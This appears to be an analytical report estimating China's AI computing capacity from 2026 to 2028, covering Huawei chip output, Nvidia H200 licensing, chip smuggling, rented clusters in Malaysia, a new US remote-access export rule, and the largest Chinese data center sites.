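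Huawei's newest system is designed around 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, according to dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026). Huawei had earlier announced a system with 15,488 chips, and the analyst Rui Ma noted that the smaller design raises questions about the company's plans for scaling up. The new version would have about the same computing power as a SuperPoD of 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. A memory shortage would explain the change, although a smaller system is also easier to build and run.

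Huawei executive Eric Xu says that chip supply falls far short of Chinese demand, and that supply and demand may not balance until 2029 globally and later in China, according to 世界新聞網. Some customers who ordered Huawei's 950DT chips in the fall of 2026 will not receive them until the second half of 2027.

### Other Chinese chipmakers

Counting only Huawei understates China's output. Huawei's best-known rival is Cambricon, a chip designer whose products are popular with ByteDance. Alibaba designs chips through its T-Head unit, Baidu has its Kunlun series, and Biren and several smaller companies also make AI chips.

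Reliable production figures for these companies are scarce, but their output can be roughly estimated from Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's production of AI computing power. If Huawei makes 880,000 H100e in 2026, the other companies would make about 220,000, for a total of about 1.1 million. China would then produce slightly more computing power in a year than Stargate Abilene has, and about three quarters as much as Colossus 2 has.

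Chinese companies other than Huawei are likely to gain share. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028, and that Huawei will get all of XMC's. Under these assumptions, the other companies' share of Chinese HBM rises from 23% in 2026 to 32% in 2028. Most of their gain is memory that Huawei would otherwise use, so it adds little to the national total.

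If the other companies' share of output matches their share of HBM, China would make about 1.1 to 1.6 million H100e in 2027 and 2.1 to 2.6 million in 2028. The 2028 estimate is less certain because it depends on how fast CXMT improves its yields and how many low-bandwidth chips Chinese companies want.

Chinese companies could supply most of their home market and still make few AI chips, because that market cannot buy enough of them. Morgan Stanley expects their share to rise from less than half in 2025 to 86% by 2030, according to 田, in *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？*. Other analysts expect 90%, with Cambricon and Huawei gaining the most, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Even in 2028, China's entire production would be well below the 4.1 million H100e planned for Meta's Hyperion. Its total production from 2026 through 2028 would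 be about 4.3 to 5.3 million H100e, close to the 4.5 million planned for Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin.

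## Nvidia chips in Chinese hands: licensed sales, smuggling and rented clusters abroad

Besides domestic chips, Chinese laboratories use Nvidia processors that they buy under US licenses, obtain illegally or rent in data centers abroad. Rented clusters supply far more computing power than licensed H200s, but a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, threatens the rentals.

| Route | Legal position, early December 2026 | Best volume estimate |
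|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | US license required; Beijing blocks large imports; Nvidia has stopped shipping | Tens of thousands in mainland China; about 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong |
| Smuggled chips | Illegal under US law | No reliable total; trade data suggest very roughly 85,000 H100e through Malaysia in 2024–25 |
| Rented clusters abroad | US license required above about 760 H100e | 1.0 to 1.2 million H100e |

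### Licensed sales of the H200

The US began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia then sold weaker models there, such as the H20. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and faster memory, so it counts as about one H100e. McGuire calculates that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20.

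The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, put the new policy into effect in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, and now it began to judge each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Exports must not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers.
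- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use.
- Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- A third party in the US must test the chips.
- Chips that pass through the US on their way to China incur a 25% tariff.

Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing wanted them to depend less on US technology. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training only, and wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

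By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter, according to two unnamed people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Another source said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Even if all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would be about 100,000.

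Nvidia's sales figures suggest deliveries on a similar scale. On November 17 the company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending October 25, covering the whole Hopper generation, not just the H200. CNA's price data imply that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 on China's unofficial market a year earlier, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, and more if Nvidia charged less. Spread over all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, it would come to only $4,000 each, so most of that stock was probably not part of the quarter's sales, unless the two sources overstated it.

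Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Unless Nvidia resumes shipments, new H200s can reach the mainland only from stock that has already left the company.

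Chinese companies are also buying weaker chips that comply with US limits. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a total list price of over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 each. These cards are probably better suited to running models than to large training jobs, but they could free more powerful chips for training.

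### What large H200 sales would change

A single large delivery could make a visible difference in China, where the largest site in Epoch AI's estimates, Ulanqab, has about 123,000 H100e. An order of 300,000 H200s installed at one site would provide about 300,000 H100e, 2.4 times as much. At 1.4 kW per H100e, the figure for Colossus 1 in early 2025, it would need about 420 MW of IT power, nearly twice what Ulanqab has now. All 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would give one site almost five times Ulanqab's computing power, but only about 40% of Colossus 2's.

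In December 2025, McGuire estimated that much larger sales, of three million H200s, would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared them equally, each would have 750,000, enough for a data center almost three times as powerful as Colossus 1.

Newer production estimates support his comparison, because even China's projected output for 2028, at most 2.6 million H100e, is smaller than three million H200s. But the rule BIS issued a month later made sales on that scale unlikely. Under its 50% cap, Nvidia could have sent three million H200s to China only after shipping six million to American customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hopper chips worldwide in 2024.

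The case for allowing sales is mostly about competition. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese rivals. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the January policy as a way to strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Trump said on November 20 that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). He added that he wanted to sell only older chips and would accept selling none.

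The argument that selling H200s to China holds back Huawei depends on those sales replacing Chinese chips. In 2026 they probably don't, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand. H200 sales would therefore add to China's total computing power and take little business from Huawei. The argument is stronger over a longer period, because Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's software have less reason to improve the tools for Huawei's chips. Beijing's limits on imports suggest that Chinese officials see the same risk.

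### Smuggling

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Epoch AI leaves them out of its estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, so its figures for China are probably too low. Customs records provide one of the few numerical clues. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

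If the missing $3.2 billion consisted entirely of H200 servers at $37,500 per chip, it would equal about 85,000 H100e. The true figure could be much higher or lower. Some of the servers may have had no AI chips, customs offices record goods in transit differently, and smugglers have a strong incentive to declare false values. The calculation also leaves out shipments through other countries.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese users. It describes purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that the US was already investigating. The $4.6 billion may include chips imported for lawful use, so it is not an estimate of smuggling.

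Judging by prices, banned chips seem to be available but scarce. CNA's source said that at the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China, cost more than 20 million yuan. If those servers also have eight chips, Blackwell cost about a third more per H100e than the H200.

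In the best-known case, the Trump administration has alleged that DeepSeek obtained Blackwell chips for its operations in Inner Mongolia, and in February 2026 a US official said that the company had trained its latest model on them. According to *DeepSeek's 1GW Ulanqab Pivot Signals China's Sovereign Compute Escalation* (Park, 2026), an apparently machine-written article, DeepSeek denied the allegations and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of smuggled hardware. No independent technical audit has confirmed the claim.

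Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, concluded that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories bear numerical traces of Blackwell hardware, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* explains that researchers can look for such traces in published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This supports the claim that Chinese developers trained on Blackwell chips, but it can't show where the chips were. A model trained on smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia might look the same as one trained on chips rented in Malaysia, a practice widely considered legal until recently.

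### Johor and the rental market

In October 2023, US rules began barring exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rules did not say whether that covered a foreign data center that kept the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

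Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, gained the most. It has land and electricity, which Singapore lacks, and direct network connections to the city. In 2025 it had 15 data centers in operation, 11 under construction and 25 more approved, with a combined capacity of 5.3 GW, a state official says in Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*. ByteDance and Tencent have a presence there, as do American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

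The largest known AI site in the state is DayOne Nusajaya. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that it has 584,000 H100e, almost five times as much as Ulanqab, and puts its capital cost at $17.9 billion. It grew in three steps:

| Date | Buildings running | H100e | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | 1–2 | 34,000 | 50 |
| Jan 2026 | 1–6 | 282,000 | 240 |
| Oct 2026 | 1–10 | 584,000 | 473 |

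The last step is the least certain. Epoch AI saw in April that Buildings 7 to 10 were nearly finished and assumed that they would take another six months to complete and start up. Its compute estimate also assumes that most of the site uses Nvidia B300s, although the owner of the chips is unknown. If the newer buildings had the same chips as the first two, which have about 0.68 H100e per kilowatt, the whole site would have only about 320,000 H100e.

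DayOne, a landlord based in Singapore, was once the international affiliate of the Chinese data center operator GDS. *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says that companies like ByteDance and Alibaba fueled the data center boom in the countries where DayOne operates, but it does not name the tenants at Nusajaya. The only Malaysian tenant of DayOne that it names, Speedmatrix, rented 18 MW, enough for roughly 12,000 to 23,000 H100e at the chip-to-power ratios of Nusajaya's older and newer buildings. Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed, one of the Southeast Asian companies that offer Chinese customers remote use of Nvidia chips.

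ByteDance's presence in Johor is better documented than which buildings it uses there. Nikkei Asia lists it among the companies building large AI facilities at Sedenak Tech Park, in the Kulai district. Alibaba's cloud division has three data centers in Johor and three around Kuala Lumpur, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report. None of these reports gives the number of chips either company rents.

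The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access gave China the equivalent of about 1 million H100s out of a national total of 4.6 million, according to ServerNews. It expected the remote share to reach 24% by the end of the year and estimated that about three quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia. In its November model, ChinaTalk estimated rented capacity at about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, roughly a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. The share is higher for training because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters.

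ChinaTalk and the think tank agree less than they appear to, because their totals for China differ. If 1.2 million H100e is a fifth of ChinaTalk's total, that total is about 6 million, a third more than the think tank's and more than twice ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of 2.8 million.

The estimates put three quarters of the 1.0 to 1.2 million rented H100e in Southeast Asia, or 750,000 to 900,000. If Chinese companies used the whole Nusajaya campus, it would account for 65% to 78% of that, leaving little for Sedenak, Kuala Lumpur, Indonesia and Thailand. Either Nusajaya also serves other customers, or it has fewer chips than Epoch AI assumes, or Chinese companies rent more than the estimates suggest.

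Before the US changed its rules, the Institute for Progress expected China's total capacity to reach 8.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million of rented capacity. It expected about 65% of the total, or 5.7 million, to come from US-designed chips. Subtracting the rented part leaves about 2.9 million H100e of imported and smuggled chips inside China.

### The US rule on remote access

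On November 16, BIS released a rule that requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives Chinese companies significant computing power. The rule took effect three days later. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, which need roughly a megawatt of IT power. DayOne Nusajaya has about 770 times that much IT power.

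The threshold also applies to data centers linked to share work, so operators can't avoid it just by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to National Law Review, the rule also covers access through intermediaries, and chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if their owner starts using them for Chinese customers. If a data center won't identify its customers' owners, the chip exporter must resolve that warning sign before shipping.

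Operators that already served such customers must obtain a license within 90 days. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS guidance of December 1 sets the deadline at February 17, 2027. The agency will decide applications case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not list the factors the agency will consider. Companies also need a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US and the exporter reports the shipments.

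The rule has gaps. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what users see on social media, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could therefore have a lawful reason to rent many chips, and regulators would have to check that it did not also train language models on them. ChinaTalk points out that the rule does not cover data centers inside the US either, though it expects BIS to clarify this.

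BIS also claims that renting to Chinese companies was already illegal under the 2023 rule. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services, which weakens its claim that it already had that authority. The claim could expose landlords and cloud companies in Johor to penalties for contracts they signed years ago.

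The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rules could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027. At Nusajaya's cost of about $31,000 per H100e, that would buy 1.4 to 2.0 million H100e. This is broadly consistent with the Institute for Progress's earlier forecast that rented capacity would grow by 1.8 million H100e that year, although newer chips should give more computing power per dollar. Kress said that demand from other customers would make up for the lost sales.

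### Enforcement

Some companies reacted before BIS had decided any licenses. On November 24 the US added Megaspeed and six related entities to its trade blacklist over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and Malaysia's trade ministry moved to warn data center operators not to host them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). DayOne, an operator in Malaysia whose planned US stock-market listing is on hold, then told its lenders it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days. Bridge Data Centres, another operator there, had already removed Megaspeed in February. Both operators depend on Western investors or banks, so they have reason to comply even if the US government is slow to act.

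It is less clear whether the government will act. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but the Commerce Department must enforce it, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favored selling US chips to China. ChinaTalk also considers it a bad sign that Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned in November during the Megaspeed scandal. Beijing has threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was due to expire at the end of November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

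Strict enforcement would affect some Chinese companies more than others. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on data centers overseas. A person familiar with Moonshot said losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model was already behind schedule in November, and a source said the restrictions could delay it into 2027. Companies have an interest in describing the rule as crippling or harmless, so these accounts are weak evidence of its eventual effect.

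Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a middle path for US policy as more likely than either deal-making with China or robust enforcement. A deal could quickly release the H200s in Hong Kong, which amount to more than half of China's expected chip output for 2026. Newer chips would take longer. Trump suggested in November that the US might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Sales would then begin in late 2028 at the earliest, too late to add much to the clusters Chinese companies can have running that year.

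## The largest clusters inside China, built and announced

The largest AI site that outside analysts have found in mainland China has about 123,000 H100e of computing power, one twelfth as much as Colossus 2. Chinese companies have announced campuses several times that size, some with a gigawatt or more of power. China can supply the land, buildings and electricity for them quickly, but it can't make enough chips to fill them.

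### Sites that outsiders have measured

The table lists the four Chinese sites with independent estimates. All the figures are Epoch AI's, and the projection for Wuhu comes from Xataka.

| Site | Chip owner | H100e, Nov 2026 | IT power (MW) | Assumed chips | Next stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | ByteDance (speculative) | 123,000 | 221 | Ascend 910C | 388,000 H100e, Sept 2027 |
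| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 104,000, Dec 2026; 141,000, Feb 2028 |
| Huawei Wuhu, Anhui | Huawei | Similar to Horinger | – | – | 151,000, Dec 2027 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba | 32,000 | 169 | Nvidia H20 | None |

VNET, a Chinese data center operator, began clearing land at Ulanqab in March 2024. Epoch AI usually assumes that a finished building takes three months to fit out. On that assumption, Building 1 opened in July 2025 with 21,000 H100e, Buildings 2 and 5 brought the total to 94,000 in November, and Building 4 brought it to 123,000 in December. Amazon started work at New Carlisle one month before VNET started at Ulanqab, and had 471,000 H100e there by December 2025.

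Ulanqab has probably not grown since. The latest satellite image, from May 2026, shows Building 9 with all its chillers and lacking only a roof, so it could open by the end of the year. The five unopened buildings in the nine-building section should average about 96 MW, or 53,000 H100e, each. If one opens in December, the site would reach about 176,000 H100e. Epoch AI dates the full 700 MW to September 1, 2027, but gives "late 2027 or early 2028" in its notes.

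The link to ByteDance is a guess, because VNET has not named the tenant. VNET describes the campus as oriented toward large language models and says it handles training-related requests.

### Horinger and Wuhu

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot, is the best-studied site in China. Epoch AI published a full report on it on November 6, 2026, and Cottier and Bye (2026) give a shorter version in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the North zone have too few cooling towers for dense AI servers, so the analysts excluded that zone and counted four buildings in the other two.

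Building 1 was running in June 2025, Building 4 in May 2026 and Building 5 in August 2026. Building 2's start date is the least certain. A local government notice recorded its completion filing around September 23, and the analysts allowed three more months to install servers, for an estimated start of December 22.

Cottier and Bye estimated which chips were inside Horinger by matching the opening dates to Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips take four months to go from sale to use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. As a check, they compared the 910C figure with the 907,000 that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have used about 11% of them, which is plausible for Huawei's own flagship site.

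The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, and even the upper bound is less than a tenth of Colossus 2. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for training and running large models, but the campus probably serves many customers, so no single laboratory is likely to have all of it.

Horinger will grow slowly. The only new building under construction in August was Building 6, which can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will install Ascend 950DTs, fill 76% of the racks (the same share as in the surrounding district), and start in February 2028. One report mentions an eventual 50 buildings, but nobody has confirmed that phase, and Huawei had not begun Building 3 in August.

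Building 6 is projected to add about 37,000 H100e and 135 MW with 76,000 chips, or roughly 0.5 H100e and 1.8 kW per chip. On these figures, the 950DT does half as much arithmetic per kilowatt as the 910C. That is surprising for a newer chip, so the power estimate may be too high.

Given these numbers, the projection for Ulanqab looks doubtful because it assumes 910Cs throughout. A campus with 388,000 H100e would need about 510,000 910Cs, half of all that Huawei will have made by the end of 2026, when the foreign memory for that chip should run out. The later buildings will more likely get Ascend 950s. If all 479 MW of new capacity went to 950DTs, it would hold about 270,000 chips and add 135,000 H100e, bringing the campus total to about 258,000 H100e.

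Huawei's site at Wuhu, in the Yangtze River basin, may overtake its Horinger campus by the end of 2027. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only Ulanqab and Wuhu likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Wuhu's hub, the "Zhonghua Data Islands", is a joint project of Huawei and China's three state telecom operators, according to Chang and Li's *China turns farmland into AI powerhouse to rival Stargate*. Tom's Hardware reports that the Financial Times described the hub as covering rice fields on a 760-acre island and quoted a supplier's executive who called it part of the "Stargate of China". The nickname exaggerates, since Huawei's 151,000 H100e at Wuhu would be about 15% of what OpenAI already has at Abilene alone.

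### Zhangbei

Alibaba's Zhangbei site has almost exactly as much power as Horinger but only 40% as much computing power, because Epoch AI now assumes it uses H20s. Construction began in May 2024, Buildings 1 to 3 were probably running by September 2025, and Buildings 4 to 6 followed in January 2026. The January date is based on a late-December image that shows snow in the fans of some chillers. Warm air from working chillers would have melted it, so those buildings were not yet at full load.

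Zhangbei could gain computing power without new construction. The same 169 MW would support about 94,000 H100e with 910Cs, at Ulanqab's computing power per megawatt, or about 120,000 with H200s, at that of Colossus 1 in early 2025. Alibaba is approved to buy H200s, but Beijing has let few into the country.

### The gigawatt announcements

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is the furthest along with a gigawatt site. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* cites a July 2026 Bloomberg report based on one person familiar with the matter. That person said Z.ai has finished the building, filled it only with Chinese chips, switched part of it on and will use it to train its GLM models. The person did not disclose the location, cost or chip supplier. The supplier is probably Huawei, whose chips Z.ai says it used for an earlier model.

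If the gigawatt is IT power and the chips are 910Cs, the site would hold about 730,000 of them. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025, so one laboratory would have needed almost the whole year's supply, and "filled" must mean something less than that. Bloomberg's source also said that Z.ai has built or operates several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Five clusters of 10,000 910Cs would total about 38,000 H100e and need less than 70 MW, a more believable figure for what Z.ai runs today.

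DeepSeek's plan is better documented, though the site is at an earlier stage. Bloomberg first reported on July 30, 2026 that DeepSeek wanted a 1 GW campus at Ulanqab (linked in ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии*, 2026). Rambler's *DeepSeek построит гигантский дата-центр во Внутренней Монголии* adds that DeepSeek would construct its own buildings and lease space from other providers. DeepSeek hoped to have part of the capacity running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. More than ten other companies have announced projects in the same city. If DeepSeek leased space from VNET, adding the two campuses together would count the same chips twice.

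In a second report, in September, Bloomberg said that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference, with no current plan to train on them (TechNode, 2026). At Horinger's per-chip figures, those chips are equivalent to about 80,000 H100e and need about 285 MW, less than a third of the announced gigawatt. For inference, they would be equivalent to perhaps 140,000 H100e, if DeepSeek's own inference tests of the chip are a good guide.

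Bloomberg reported that Huawei may need more than a year to deliver even this first order. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* relays Bloomberg's estimate that a shortage of parts such as advanced memory could limit 950DT output to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026. Epoch AI estimates output of 320,000. At that level, DeepSeek's order would take half of the year's production, and Huawei has other customers to supply.

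The Chinese energy company Envision has announced the largest number of chips, with a Galaxy campus at Ulanqab designed for up to a million accelerators. Xataka has described a Chinese building with room for the same number, which is probably the same project. On November 2, 2026, Envision announced that a new kind of high-voltage direct-current power system was already running at the campus, according to *Huawei*, a page in Baxtel's data center directory. The announcement did not include the number of installed chips. A million 950DTs would need about 1.8 GW of IT power and three years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate.

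ByteDance is building its own campus in Datong, Shanxi, with room for 15,604 server cabinets, according to Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026*. The listed investment is 4.5 billion yuan, about $614 million. At Ulanqab's estimated cost of $38 million per megawatt, including chips, that would pay for only 16 MW, so the figure probably covers the buildings but not the computers.

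### Huawei's SuperClusters

Huawei's largest announced system, the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, is a product that a customer could order and has no fixed location. Huawei introduced it at its conference in September 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster*, 2025). It joins 64 SuperPoDs of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs each, or about 524,000 chips in total. Its stated 8-bit speed of 524 exaflops equals about 265,000 H100e, and the chips would need about 930 MW.

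Huawei planned to launch its SuperCluster in the fourth quarter of 2026 and called it the most powerful computing cluster in the world. According to Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, Huawei based this on its claim that the SuperCluster would be 1.3 times as powerful as xAI's Colossus. The claim was fair when Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100e, but by the planned launch date, Colossus 2 had 5.6 times the computing power of a full SuperCluster.

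One SuperCluster would also use most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese companies are projected to produce in 2027. At 96 to 144 GB per chip, it would need 50 to 75 million GB, while Epoch AI's model implies total Chinese production of about 77 million GB that year.

The individual SuperPoDs are more realistic. At full size, each has about 4,000 H100e by the specifications in TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026). Huawei said in September that they had entered large-scale commercial use, according to *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) in Global Times, a state newspaper. But 聯合新聞網 reported that Huawei was still testing the large training systems late in the year.

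At the same conference Huawei presented the SuperPoD for its next chip, the Ascend 960. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes clusters of 15,488 chips and a top speed of 120 exaflops. At one H100e per chip, 15,488 chips would reach about 31 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, so the 120-exaflop figure must cover several systems or use lower precision. A SuperCluster of 64 smaller systems, with 4,096 chips each, would have about 262,000 H100e and use nearly every 960DT that Huawei could make from Chinese HBM in 2027.

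Such totals need checking. In August 2025, for example, Huawei Cloud said that its site at Gui'an, in Guizhou Province, had joined 432 of its 384-chip systems into a cluster of 160,000 accelerators, which had run without major incidents for more than two years (Gizmochina, 2025). That many 910Cs would equal about 126,000 H100e, slightly more than Ulanqab. But Huawei only began supplying the 910C in volume in 2025, so a cluster of them could not have been running for two years. The 160,000 is more likely the maximum size that the design allows. Taipei Times (2026) describes a Huawei complex in Guizhou as the company's largest data center. Cottier and Bye did not name it among the sites likely to match Horinger, so it probably holds mostly ordinary servers.

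### Testing the plans against chip supply

The table converts each plan to chips, power and H100e, using the figures from Ulanqab for the 910C and from Horinger's Building 6 for the 950DT. The last column is the number of chips divided by Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of that chip.

| Plan | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | Years of output at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's first order (950DT) | 160,000 | 285 | 80,000 | 0.5 |
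| Atlas 950 SuperCluster (950DT) | 524,000 | 930 | 265,000 | 1.6 |
| 1 GW campus (950DT) | 563,000 | 1,000 | 280,000 | 1.8 |
| 1 GW campus (910C) | 730,000 | 1,000 | 560,000 | 1.7 |
| Million-accelerator campus (950DT) | 1,000,000 | 1,780 | 500,000 | 3.1 |

A gigawatt of 910Cs would take 64% of the total computing power of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026. A gigawatt of 950DTs would take about a third, because each chip does less arithmetic. If the announced gigawatts include cooling and other overhead, these requirements fall by up to 30%, but a gigawatt campus of 910Cs would still need almost half of Huawei's 2026 output.

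At least three companies have announced a campus of this size. VNET's wider 10 GW project, which includes the Ulanqab campus, would hold 2.8 to 5.6 million H100e at these ratios. All of China's chipmakers together will make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026.

### Why power and land are not the limit

Running all the AI chips China produces in 2026 would take only about 2 to 4 GW of IT power, a modest amount for a country where one data center operator plans to build 10 GW by 2036. Goujon and colleagues rate China as the leader in the energy layer of the AI industry, and the US and its allies as dominant in semiconductors.

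Meta's Prometheus had finished tents but too little power, whereas Horinger will have more cooling than its servers need even after Building 2 opens.

Government policy has also made power cheap for AI. The "East Data, West Compute" program, launched in 2021, steers data centers from the crowded coast to inland provinces with spare land and electricity. Zhangbei qualified because of its wind and solar power. Local subsidies cover up to half of a data center's power bill, according to Sinolytics, a German research firm focused on China. Ascend chips use more than twice as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same arithmetic, and the subsidies roughly cancel the extra cost.

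Land is even less of a constraint. According to TechRadar, a full SuperPoD takes up about 1,000 square meters, so 64 of them would need about 64,000. ByteDance's Datong campus covers more than three times that area.

Power could still delay individual projects. China Unicom, a state telecom operator, expects each construction phase at comparable sites in Ulanqab to take at least six months, and more than ten companies are building in the city at once. These delays matter little as long as chips take longer to arrive than substations.

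### Why the chips are spread over many sites

If one Chinese company had received all of Huawei's 2026 output, it could have built a site with about 880,000 H100e, more than Amazon has at New Carlisle. But DeepSeek, Z.ai, ByteDance, the telecom operators and Huawei's own cloud service all want the chips, and Shilov reports that domestic demand has led Huawei to shelve its plans to sell them worldwide. Huawei has no obvious reason to favor one buyer so heavily that the others look elsewhere.

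Local governments also spread China's computing capacity across many sites. Sinolytics counts more than 30 cities building AI centers, and state-backed centers must use Chinese chips. It put national capacity in mid-2025 at 788 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 800,000 H100e. Split evenly among 30 cities, that would be about 27,000 H100e each. Hanso (2025) counted 633 large and hyperscale data centers and 14 national supercomputing centers in China in 2023.

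Neighboring buildings often belong to different companies. Baxtel's directory lists ten China Telecom facilities and one China Mobile facility within 2.6 km of Huawei's Horinger campus. If one company owned them all, they would form one of the largest sites in the country by area. Under Epoch AI's definition they count separately, and they may have no fast network between them.

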